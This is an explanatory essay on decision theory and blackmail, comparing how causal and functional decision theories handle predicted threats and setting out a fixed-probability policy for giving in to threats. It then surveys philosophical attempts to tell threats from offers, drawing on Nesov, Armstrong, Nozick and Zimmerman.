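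In a related objection, MacAskill imagines a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch its recommendation, and he finds it implausible that a minute change could matter so much. His critics answered that every theory has such switching points. For example, a traveller comparing two hotels changes her mind when one becomes a cent cheaper. But the traveller is almost indifferent at that point, so the reply works for FDT only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. If it is all or nothing, a minute change in the blackmailer could reduce Fiona's estimate of the cost of refusing from $1,000,000 to almost nothing.

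### Making oneself irrational

People who think the target should pay can still agree that it is better to be someone who refuses. The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which draws on Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and says he will shoot the man's children, one at a time, unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Opening the safe might not help, since the robber may kill the family to get rid of witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational, and he cheerfully invites the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally.

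Causal decision theorists say much the same about predictors. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* describes the philosopher James Joyce's position on Newcomb's problem. Joyce holds that if an agent knows she is about to face such a predictor, it is rational for her to become the type of person who takes one box. Once the predictor has made the forecast, taking both boxes is better whatever type she is. Joyce sees no inconsistency between these two claims. By the same reasoning, a blackmailer's target should bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer predicts her response. If she has not bound herself, refusing is a mistake, even though blackmailers usually avoid people they expect to refuse.

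MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because the disposition is rational and the act that results from it is irrational, so no single thing is both. He proposes a global version of CDT, which judges acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. Under this theory, a person can be right to become someone who refuses threats, even if it is wrong to refuse once a threat has been made.

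Schwarz would change what the target wants. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who can predict this will leave him alone. One of Schwarz's critics objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, since a change of desires could fix almost any faulty decision theory. There is also a problem with how much pride the target would need. In Mechanical Blackmail, it would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him, and a target that proud would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everybody, whom Fiona would sensibly pay.

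The main weakness of binding oneself is that, according to CDT, it only helps against later predictions. It works on the robber because he sees the drug take effect and changes his plans. But in Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself, so a CDT agent declines.

Yudkowsky and Soares find this damning because they think a correct theory should endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any that had already begun. Joyce regards this inconsistency over time as rational. The limitation probably matters little for most people, because nobody has yet modelled them closely enough. Barnett expects artificial agents to be more exposed, since others may be able to read and exploit their source code.

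### Who does better, and in which problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They say anybody would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, so it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill replies that his hopes for a daughter would depend on the world she lived in. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

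Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a world unfair, because it punishes people for how they decide rather than for what they do. They give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose the action that comes first alphabetically. The rule would do well if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who followed it, but that wouldn't make it a good rule.

But this notion of fairness requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour, and Schwarz asks what kind of dependence this is. A causal decision theorist will say that the target's loss depends on her response and also on whether the program is already running, which she can no longer control, so Mechanical Blackmail isn't fair on that reading. An evidential decision theorist can choose a reading on which EDT does best. FDT does best only if "depends" has the meaning FDT gives it.

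Demski offers a more exact standard, which represents the problem as a tree of chance events and choices by a single agent and judges each policy by its expected value at the start of the tree. UDT picks the policy that is best from the start, while CDT requires the agent's choice to be best from each later point as well. MacAskill objected that an agent who at first preferred avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and liked hummus better, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy from the start is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the objection, because judging policies from the start doesn't stop an agent from learning. But UDT meets the standard by definition, so the fact that it does so cannot show that the standard is right.

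Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. His measure and Demski's give opposite results for Mechanical Blackmail. At Yudkowsky and Soares's error rate of 0.09 percent, the losses are:

| Average loss | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | $1,000 | $900 |
| Those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

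Both sides accept these figures. The top row is the right one for deciding what kind of agent to be or to build. That doesn't show that a target who knows she is in the bottom row should act as if she didn't know. Barnett takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but he agrees with Joyce that the wealth of people who take one box is a poor argument for doing so, because a decision theory should judge options from the agent's own point of view. He takes one box because, even from that point of view, the agent knows that the prediction reliably tracks her choice.

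Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT seems to do worse over a whole life. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and happy. Critics replied that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only has to think it likely that the choices were the same. The disagreement depends on how similar two decisions must be for FDT to treat them as one, which nobody has settled.

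### What the letter proves

If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, no one who would refuse to pay ever receives the letter. A commenter on Schwarz's critique thought this defeated his argument, because an FDT agent could then never refuse and lose $1,000,000. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors.

Even if the predictor is perfect, the letter gives the target no reason to refuse, since receiving it means that she will pay. If she refuses anyway, the predictor wasn't perfect, and the blackmailer's program publishes the material.

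Even if the predictor is fallible, receiving the letter is strong evidence that the target will pay. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that she would refuse, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and 0.09 percent of those who would refuse. When the letter arrives, she should raise her probability of paying from 1 percent to about 92 percent. She may have overestimated her resolve, and the blackmailer apparently knows her better than she knows herself. A target who really is certain to refuse can only conclude that the blackmailer has made a mistake or never cared how she would respond.

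One defender of FDT suggested that a target who refuses is probably not the real target but a hypothetical version the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This is a good answer if the hypothetical version exists only as an idea in the blackmailer's mind, but it is less convincing if the blackmailer runs a simulation that also believes it is real.

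### Might the target be the simulation?

Suppose the blackmailer predicts the target's response by simulating the target reading the letter. She starts the program if the simulated target pays and does nothing if the simulated target refuses. The real and simulated targets have the same experiences, and neither can tell which one they are. Suppose also that both care only about the real target's money.

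This gives a CDT agent a causal reason to refuse, because if she is the simulation, her choice comes before the blackmailer's decision and helps to cause it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what she expects herself to do.

If she expects to pay, she expects both the simulated and the real target to see the letter, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. She then compares her options while assuming that the other target will pay:

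| | She is the simulation | She is real | Average loss to the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The real target gets the letter and pays $1,000 | She pays $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | The real target gets no letter | She loses $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

Paying is far better, so she pays, as she expected to. Refusing would look better only if she were more than 99.9 percent sure that she was the simulation.

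If she expects to refuse, she expects the simulation to refuse as well. The blackmailer would then never send a real letter, so if she is reading a letter, she must be the simulation. Refusing costs the real target nothing. If she paid, the blackmailer would send the real target a letter, and the real target would presumably refuse to pay and lose $1,000,000. She therefore refuses, again as she expected.

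Both expectations are self-confirming. The real target loses $1,000 if she expects to pay and nothing if she expects to refuse. But an agent who expects to pay cannot reach the better outcome by thinking about a single act, because when she considers refusing, she still assumes that the other target pays. The argument shows, surprisingly, that a CDT agent can consistently refuse, but not that she must.

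It also depends on the simulated target caring about the real one. If each target cares only about herself, and the simulation ends as soon as it has answered, the simulated target has nothing at stake, so she need only consider the possibility that she is real, and she pays. A commenter on MacAskill's critique made this point about Bomb, and added that UDT cannot represent such selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any person in them as "me". He thought this was a real problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but not for designing artificial agents.

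A blackmailer may not need to simulate her target. If she predicts the response from the target's past behaviour, or from what similar people have done, there is no simulated target who could read the letter and refuse.

### Acts and commitments

MacAskill says FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. Those theories judge acts directly, while FDT seems to judge them by whether they conform to the best decision procedure. One way to reconcile the two camps is to read FDT as a theory of commitment, which describes what a person would have been wise to commit to. She could make a single general commitment today to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. If a blackmailer's letter came next year, she would refuse to pay. She could do so without claiming that refusing changes the past, and she could admit that it would cost her $999,000.

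A causal decision theorist can recommend making this commitment, at least for its effect on later predictions, so much of the argument is about what should be called rational. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions, so it makes no sense to praise the commitment and condemn the refusal it requires. Whether a person could keep such a commitment with $1,000,000 at stake is a separate, psychological question.

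Part of the disagreement is still about what to do. Suppose a target has never made any commitment, and the letter comes from someone who predicted her response before she had heard of any of these theories. Under CDT she should pay, but under FDT she should refuse if the prediction was accurate enough.

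## Giving in with a fixed probability

A target can decide in advance to give in to a particular threat with a fixed probability, instead of always giving in or always refusing. When the threat arrives, he rolls dice to decide. If he picks the probability well, he gives in most of the time, but the threatener still expects to do worse than if she had left him alone.

### From fair shares to threats

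The idea comes from bargaining. In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split $10, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Under CDT and EDT, a responder should accept even $1, so a proposer who can predict him offers only $1. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that a responder who predictably rejects anything below $9 will get $9 from a proposer who follows CDT. If both players follow LDT and know each other's algorithms, each would like to make a demand that the other treats as settled. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution to this problem.

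Yudkowsky had begun to develop this idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He imagines two agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent now offers a bargain that would give it 14 points and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the other agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because an agent that accepted would get the same offer from everyone who could read its code.

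But suppose the other agent honestly believes that a fair bargain would give it 13 points and its partner 11. The two could settle on 11 points for that agent and 10 for its partner. Both would do better than by defecting, but the agent with the skewed idea of fairness would get less than the 12 it could have had by cooperating fully. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. He noted that this rules out giving in to blackmail.

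A commenter on the post suggested a lottery instead. The first agent could accept the 11–13 bargain with 80 percent probability and otherwise defect. Its partner would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as from the fair bargain. If the probability of acceptance were slightly lower, the partner would expect fewer points from insisting on the 11–13 bargain than from agreeing to the fair one. Yudkowsky's 2016 page applies a similar lottery to the Ultimatum game.

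The lottery also appears in *planecrash*, a long online story that Glowfic Wiki credits to lintamande and Iarwain, Yudkowsky's pen name. Children in the story learn to divide 12 sweets. If one child proposes to keep seven, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. A child whose offer is rejected knows that nobody is punishing her, because everyone follows the same procedure. In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended the method from dividing money to threats in general. He argued that a target can give in most of the time and still make it a bad idea to threaten them.

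### The rule

Let q be the probability that the target gives in once threatened. The threatener gains g if he gives in, and loses k if he refuses and she carries out the threat. On average, the threat is worth

qg − (1 − q)k

to her. Making no threat is worth f, so the threat doesn't pay if

qg − (1 − q)k < f

Adding k to both sides gives q(g + k) < f + k, and therefore

q < (f + k) / (g + k)

The target can give in with any probability below this limit, but should not reach it, because at the limit the threatener would on average neither gain nor lose by making the threat.

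The limit is high if the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat, or if success would gain her little more than she would have had anyway. The target's losses, c if he gives in and L if he doesn't, do not affect the limit, but they determine how much he can expect to lose when somebody threatens him despite the policy.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the Ultimatum game, an unfair offer corresponds to the threat. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, so f is $5. If the proposer offers $4, she keeps $6 when he accepts and gets nothing when he rejects, so g is $6 and k is 0. If he accepts with any probability below 5/6, she expects less than the $5 she would get from a fair offer. For an offer of $1, the limit is 5/9.

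| Offer | Limit on accepting | Responder's average gain | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.3% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

At each of these limits, the proposer averages $5. A responder who rejected every unfair offer would give her an even stronger reason to be fair, but would get nothing whenever she made an unfair one.

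Yudkowsky's formula raises the fraction to the power 1.01, so the proposer does slightly worse the less she offers. By his figures, the responder accepts $4 with 83 percent probability, which leaves the proposer with $4.98 on average and the responder with $3.32. Offering $1 instead of a fair split costs the proposer only about three cents on average.

People are usually harsher than this. In one experiment that Yudkowsky reports, responders accepted $4 in 79 percent of cases, $3 in 45 percent and $1 in 20 percent. A proposer facing them would average $4.74 by offering $4 but only $1.80 by offering $1. Among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, about 92 percent accepted $4, so a proposer would have done better offering them $4 than $5.

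Responders also accept $2 far more often if they know that the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. This fits the reasoning behind the rule, since rejecting $2 can't encourage a better offer if the proposer couldn't make one. It doesn't show that people calculate anything like these probabilities.

### Chicken

Samin's main example of a threat is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if neither swerves, each loses 100 points. Samin takes the fair outcome to be tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each driver 2 points on average.

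Suppose one driver instead commits herself to going straight on. Here g is 5, k is 100 and f is 2, so the limit is 102/105, or about 97 percent. The other driver's possible responses compare as follows:

| Response to the commitment | Target's average payoff | Threatener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | 5 |
| Swerve with probability 97% | −3.97 | 1.85 |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 |

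Once the threatener has committed herself, the target would still do best to swerve every time. He scores about 3 points less on average if he follows the rule, and 99 less if he never swerves. But a threatener who knows his policy has a reason to accept the coin toss, because she averages 2 points from it and 1.85 from threatening him.

The rule can also benefit him even if threateners often misjudge him. Suppose she would always threaten a driver who always swerves, and would otherwise agree to the coin toss. Swerving with a probability of 97 percent is then better for him than always swerving if she mistakenly threatens him less than about half the time. Never swerving is better than always swerving only if she makes that mistake less than 3 percent of the time.

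Even rare crashes do a lot of harm. With a 3 percent chance of a crash, the two drivers together lose just over 2 points on average, whereas they gain 4 with the coin toss.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Neither Yudkowsky's bargaining posts nor Samin's essay applies the rule to Mechanical Blackmail, but the calculation is simple. With g = $1,000, k = $1,000,000 and f = 0, the limit is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9 percent. A target who has received the letter and pays with this probability expects to lose about $2,000, half from paying and half from the small chance of publication.

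The last column of the next table shows how often the blackmailer could threaten the target by mistake before paying every time became the better policy, assuming that she threatens everyone who always pays.

| Chance of paying | Target's average loss per threat | Blackmailer's average result per threat | Highest tolerable rate of mistaken threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | +$1,000 | – |
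| 99.9% | $1,999 | −$1 | 50% |
| 99% | $10,990 | −$9,010 | 9.1% |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | 0.1% |

This greatly weakens one objection to a policy of refusing. Fiona, who always refuses, can tolerate mistaken threats in only one case in a thousand, while a target who pays 99.9 percent of the time can tolerate them in half of all cases.

But he has very little margin for error. A blackmailer who thought he would pay with 99.95 percent probability would expect to make about $500 from the threat, so she would send it. Paying only 99 percent of the time would protect him against this misjudgement, but each threat he received would then cost him over five times as much.

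The rule doesn't satisfy a causal decision theorist either. If the dice come up for refusal, CDT still recommends that the target ignore them and pay. The rule makes such cases rare and reduces the average cost of the policy from $999,000 per threat to about $1,000. It still requires one threatened target in a thousand to accept ruin when he could have paid to avoid it.

### Threats that cost nothing to carry out

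If making no threat is worth nothing to the threatener, the limit is k/(g + k), where k is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat and g is what it gains from payment. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher demands $100 million and would lose at least $150 million by releasing the virus. If the loss is exactly $150 million, the limit is 60 percent. An agent that pays with nearly this probability expects to lose about $120 million once threatened, compared with $100 million from paying and $150 million from refusing. The lottery saves the agent much less here than in Mechanical Blackmail.

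Suppose next that a blackmailer demands $1,000 and would lose only $10 by carrying out her threat. The limit falls to about 1 percent. If she would lose nothing, it falls to zero, because even a small chance of payment makes the threat worth sending. A target who follows the rule then always refuses. The rule is therefore least useful against someone like a hacker who would lose nothing by publishing stolen files.

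In the Ultimatum game, the limits are above 50 percent even though k is zero there too, because the proposer can get $5 by making a fair offer and so gives something up whenever she makes an unfair one. The result depends heavily on f, and people can disagree about what the threatener would have done if she had made no threat.

### What the target has to know

The limit depends on the threatener's payoffs, which the target may not know. Samin advises the target to refuse if he knows nothing about them. If the target knows a little, he can give in with a probability low enough that the threatener wouldn't gain from the threat under any payoffs the target considers possible.

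This gives the threatener a reason to exaggerate how much she would lose by carrying out the threat, because a larger k raises the limit. Suppose a blackmailer would lose $10,000 by publishing but convinces the target that she would lose $1,000,000. The target then pays with a probability of 99.9 percent, although the true limit is about 91 percent, and she gains about $989 per threat on average. The target therefore needs evidence of her losses that she can't easily fake.

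The threatener must also know the target's policy. If she can't tell targets apart, she will respond to their average behavior, and a few who give in more often can make it profitable to threaten them all. In Yudkowsky's example, responders accept an offer of $3 with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts $3 with 90 percent probability, the proposer earns more by offering $3 than by offering $5. With Yudkowsky's gentler formula, about one dove in 80 responders would be enough. He suggests that this may explain why people punish low offers more severely than the formula would.

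The rule works only if the target's random device is unpredictable even to someone who can simulate him. A blackmailer who can predict its result, as well as the target's policy, will send her letter only when he is going to pay. She would then collect $1,000 from him 99.9 percent of the time and never have to publish anything. An artificial agent that generated its random numbers from its own source code would be easy to exploit in this way.

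The threatener also has to believe that the target will act on the result of the random draw. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes giving his boss a list showing the probability that he would stay in his job after each possible performance rating. The probabilities ranged from 100 percent for the highest rating to 50 percent if the company put him on a formal improvement plan. He got an average rating, which meant a 90 percent chance of staying, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

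His boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to publish a hash of the random number in advance, a code computed from the number that would expose any later change, but the company didn't think this was necessary. He ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology firm, where people were used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter warned that in most other workplaces the same list would look like a nasty trick and damage his relations with colleagues.

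Even a threatener who believes all this may not respond as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that she cares only about her average payoff. A proposer who needs $6 tonight to get home may prefer an 83 percent chance of $6 to a certain $5. In principle, the payoffs can be utilities that already include her attitude to risk, but the target will often know only the sums of money. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* thought an optimistic proposer might make a low offer because she expected to be lucky. The rule also doesn't deter a threatener who committed herself without considering how the target would respond, although Samin would have the target follow it anyway.

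### Second offers

The calculations for the Ultimatum game assume that a rejection ends the game. If the proposer can try again, and the responder treats each offer separately, she can start at $1 and add a dollar after every rejection, so they always reach a deal eventually. With the limits in the table, she averages $8.33 and he averages $1.67.

The responder might try to prevent this by resolving never to accept another unfair offer once he has rejected one, but the proposer can still exploit him. She first demands a 9:1 split, which he accepts a little over half the time. If he rejects it, she offers an even split, and he accepts. She averages about $7.20 and he about $2.80, although he has followed the rule at every step.

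He wrongly assumes that she gets nothing after a rejection. She gets $5, so k is −5 and the limit is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), or zero. He should therefore reject the 9:1 demand every time. Samin similarly advises that if the other side might make a better offer later, the target should refuse the first one outright, explain his policy, and save the lottery for an offer that really is final. The target could also keep making counteroffers that favour himself until the other side won't improve its offer.

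This works less well if a second offer has an innocent explanation. A buyer may try another seller, find the price there worse than she expected, and come back with a better offer. Refusing to reopen the negotiation would lose a good trade, but reopening it rewards people who only pretend to have learned something. Samin's critics pointed out this difficulty, and he didn't give a general solution.

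The second offer can also come from a different bargain. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky warned that selling someone half as many goods on unfair terms doesn't deter her if she can buy the other half next door on the same terms. For a threat, f and k similarly have to reflect what the threatener could get elsewhere or by making another demand. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threatener can't reduce her demand after a refusal, because the program is already running.

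### Disagreement about what is fair

Both players may follow the rule honestly and still lose money, through no fault of their own, because they disagree about what is fair. If the proposer believes she deserves $6 and the responder thinks they deserve $5 each, he rejects her offer of $4 one time in six. On average, they lose $1.67 of the $10. If she believes she deserves $9, they lose $4.44. These losses are much smaller than if the responder rejected every offer he thought unfair.

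*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes Yudkowsky's original idea, has an example in which both sides ask for too much. Two players could get 1 point each by cooperating fully. Each thinks he should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and each insists that the other lose a further 0.1 for every point by which he falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both will accept gives them about 0.77 points each, so they lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had. The post also proves that an acceptable outcome always exists under certain conditions. One condition is that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that he thinks leaves him unexploited.

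Stuart Armstrong, replying to the 2013 post, proposed reducing the loss by giving each player what the other thinks is fair for him. In Yudkowsky's example, one agent thinks both should get 12 points and the other thinks the split should be 11 and 13, so they would get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Claiming more doesn't change a player's own share, but it reduces the other player's. A critic pointed out that the slightest spite, or a small error, could then lead someone to make an extreme claim. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player who makes such a claim loses at least a little. Armstrong had previously proved that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and give agents no reason to lie about what they want, so some loss may be unavoidable.

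The method doesn't determine which split is fair, and a greedy player could use a similar lottery to demand more than half. Yudkowsky says that a proposer facing a machine designed to reject anything below $9 should offer $9 with at most 55 percent probability. The machine then averages less than the $5 it could get from an even split. But if its designer thinks $9 is the fair share, the two sides will keep failing to agree.

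In *planecrash*, the children gradually learn to agree about fairness, and fewer of their offers fail. Samin doesn't expect unrelated agents to do this, and thinks a target certainly shouldn't change his idea of fairness to favour the other side. One critic replied that the losses could then be almost as bad as those from never giving in, because real disputes involve many more issues than dividing $10. But a target who became more generous after each failed bargain would give others a reason to let bargains fail.

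DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* takes a different approach to conflicts between AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that none of them does worse, whatever strategies they started with. It can make conflict less harmful even if the parties don't agree on what is fair, but they may already have made commitments that rule it out.

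## How to tell a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats needs some way to tell them from offers, because a target who refused every demand would also miss out on good bargains. The lottery also needs a way to tell them apart, because its limit depends on f, the threatener's payoff from making no threat.

A threat and an offer can have the same outcomes for agreeing and refusing. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing harmful threats, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. If Alice presses a button, Bob loses everything and she loses $500. She demands $1,000 from him not to press it. In a second case, Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. Together they could earn $10,500 from a business that neither could run alone, and Alice offers to join him if she can keep $1,500 of it. In both cases, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000 if he agrees. If he refuses,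 and Alice presses the button in the first case, she ends up with $9,500 and he has nothing.

| | Alice has the button | Alice proposes the business |
|---|---|---|
| Bob agrees | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, and Alice does as she said | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |
| Alice proposes nothing | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

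Bob has the same choice in both stories, but the first is extortion and the second is a generous offer. They differ only in the baseline (the last row), which is what would have happened if Alice had asked for nothing.

### A default that can no longer happen

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on decision theory, objected that the payoffs don't define this baseline, which he called the default. Once Bob has heard the demand, he knows that Alice hasn't left him alone. If he may still compare his options with a world in which she did, he could just as well compare them with one in which somebody gave him $1,000 for nothing. But without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would count as doing you a favor. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is only a name for demands that people's intuitions already tell them to refuse. If so, people who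 are advised not to give in to blackmail must still rely on intuition for the difficult part, which is deciding which demands are blackmail.

Commenters replied that Alice really could have left Bob alone, and might have done so if he were known for refusing. They also pointed out that people want traders, but not threateners, to approach them. Paying a blackmailer encourages her to dig up more secrets, while buying from a trader encourages him to stock more goods. Nesov agreed that the difference lies in how one would want to influence the other side's earlier choice.

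A target who compares policies can use this idea without defining blackmail. Suppose Alice can predict Bob's answer. If his policy is to agree, he ends up with $9,000 in both stories. If his policy is to refuse, he ends up with $10,000 if she has the button, because she then has no reason to threaten him, but with nothing if she is proposing the business. So he should refuse in the first story and agree in the second. But to work this out, he has to know what Alice would do if she expected him to refuse, which is the baseline problem again.

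Real opponents often disagree about the baseline. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans' baseline was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the baseline seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing could count as extortion compared with that.

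### What the harm costs the threatener

One possible test is whether carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off than never making the demand. This is one of Armstrong's conditions for extortion, and it is also part of the working definition of a threat.

The blackmail in Mechanical Blackmail clearly counts as a threat, because publication would hurt the blackmailer as well as the target. A landlord's eviction notice usually doesn't. Suppose a tenant has stopped paying his rent of $1,000 a month, eviction would cost the landlord $3,000, and somebody else is waiting to move in. The new tenant's rent would cover the cost in three months, so eviction is in the landlord's interest and the notice isn't a threat. If nobody else wanted the flat, the landlord would lose $3,000 by evicting the tenant, and the notice would be a threat.

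Strikers also lose wages they would have kept if they had never asked for more, so a strike is a threat under this test, however reasonable the demand. Armstrong accepts this kind of result. He thinks it is possible to extort fair treatment, and that many civil rights era boycotts would count as extortion on some views of the default.

Suppose a seller names $100 as her final price for a lamp she values at $60. If the buyer walks away, the seller still has the lamp, so she is no worse off than before they met. But perhaps they would have settled on $80 if she hadn't committed to $100. Compared with that sale, losing the buyer costs her $20, so her final price looks like a threat.

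The test misses some obvious threats. By this test, a hacker who would lose nothing by publishing stolen files isn't making a threat, although he is plainly blackmailing their owner. Robert Nozick discussed a similar case in his 1969 article "Coercion". A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), sets out his examples, in which an employer tells workers that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is making a threat if he would rather stay open, or if he doesn't care either way but wants to influence the vote. If he would rather close and is only informing them, he is giving a warning. The case is disputed if he would rather close but tells them his plan to deter them from voting for the union.

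The cost test can also give the wrong result when a threat has an audience. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, she can publish his secrets to frighten the other nineteen into paying. She may even hope that one resists. Because publishing benefits her overall, she would not be threatening him under the cost test. To avoid this result, the test has to leave out whatever she gains by frightening other people.

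### A target who cannot respond

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed finding the default another way, by asking what the other side would do if it thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. If the other side would not plan the harm in that case, the demand is a threat.

This handles the hacker's case better. If he thought the owner of the files couldn't respond, he would have no reason to publish them, even if publishing had no downside for him. The extorter with twenty targets might still ruin one who couldn't respond, as an example to the others, so in her case we have to suppose she thinks none of them can respond.

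A landlord with another tenant waiting would evict someone who had stopped paying, even if that person never opened his post and so couldn't be swayed by a warning. Samin makes the same distinction. Agents who follow his advice pay their rent because the landlord would otherwise evict them to get rent from someone else. They would not pay if the eviction were only a way to make them pay. Strikers do use harm this way, since they would gain nothing by striking against an employer who was legally unable to raise their wages, though some might leave for better jobs.

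The seller's final price of $100 is harder to classify, because a buyer can be unresponsive in more than one way. If he would not buy the lamp at any price, she would keep it. If he would pay exactly $80 whatever she said, she would take the $80, so she insists on $100 only because she thinks he might give in. Another commenter had objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a well-defined agent, and whether the seller's price counts as a threat depends on which such agent one imagines.

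The test also covers some business practices that few people would call extortion. One commenter mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that put uncomfortable benches in third class to encourage passengers to buy second-class tickets. A company would have no reason to do this if passengers bought the same tickets regardless. The commenter thought people's strong dislike of such practices might be related to their dislike of blackmail.

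### The Baron and the Countess

Armstrong wrote a series of comic stories in which blackmail gradually turns into trade. A Baron owns some love letters that would embarrass both him and a Countess. He gives them to an acolyte, with strict instructions to publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Publication would hurt the Baron too, so his plan makes sense only as a way to get the vase. But a servant has broken the vase, so the acolyte publishes the letters.

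The Countess later acquires one of the god Hermes's winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the other. The Baron remembers seeing the other one in a shop and hurries to buy it first, so he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for a sandal, he will lose money if she doesn't buy it, and she would much prefer him not to interfere. The same was true of the letters. But merchants regularly buy things they don't want in order to sell them to people who do.

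The Baron then discovers that he already owns the sandal and only needs to cancel an order donating it to charity. When a puppy destroys it, he has a new one made for 19.98 pieces of silver and publicly commits to accepting no less than 20. He would still profit at 19.99, so the commitment helps him only if it makes the Countess pay more. At one point he feels ashamed and considers giving her the sandal, but decides against it. Armstrong asks whether even this decision is blackmail.

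David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) suggests a way to separate some of these cases. In one example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job at very low pay. Zimmerman regards the offer as coercive if the employer is keeping her there, for instance by stopping anyone from building boats. His baseline is the situation she would be in without this interference. By the same reasoning, the Baron's race to the shop is suspect because it takes away the Countess's chance to buy the sandal herself, while his later decision not to give it away takes nothing from her. But anyone who buys the last item in a shop also takes away other customers' chance to buy it, so Zimmerman's approach needs a rule about which kinds of interference count.

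### What the target could expect anyway

Nozick compared what will happen if the target refuses a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If refusing would leave the target worse off than normal, the proposal is a threat. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her money is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally suffer for it. A holiday salesman is making an offer, because a customer who refuses to pay simply gets no holiday, which is what she could have expected anyway.

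"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every day, then proposes to spare him tomorrow's beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers, so the slave has received a threat.

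What usually happens is a poor baseline for judging whether a price rise is a threat. The handout on Nozick gives the example of a shop that has sold bread for 10 Turkish lira for a year and then raises the price sharply. Customers are worse off than they expected, but the shop has surely not threatened them. A companion handout, also called *Coercion* (2026), attributes the same objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who said that a merchant raising his prices is merely making a poorer offer.

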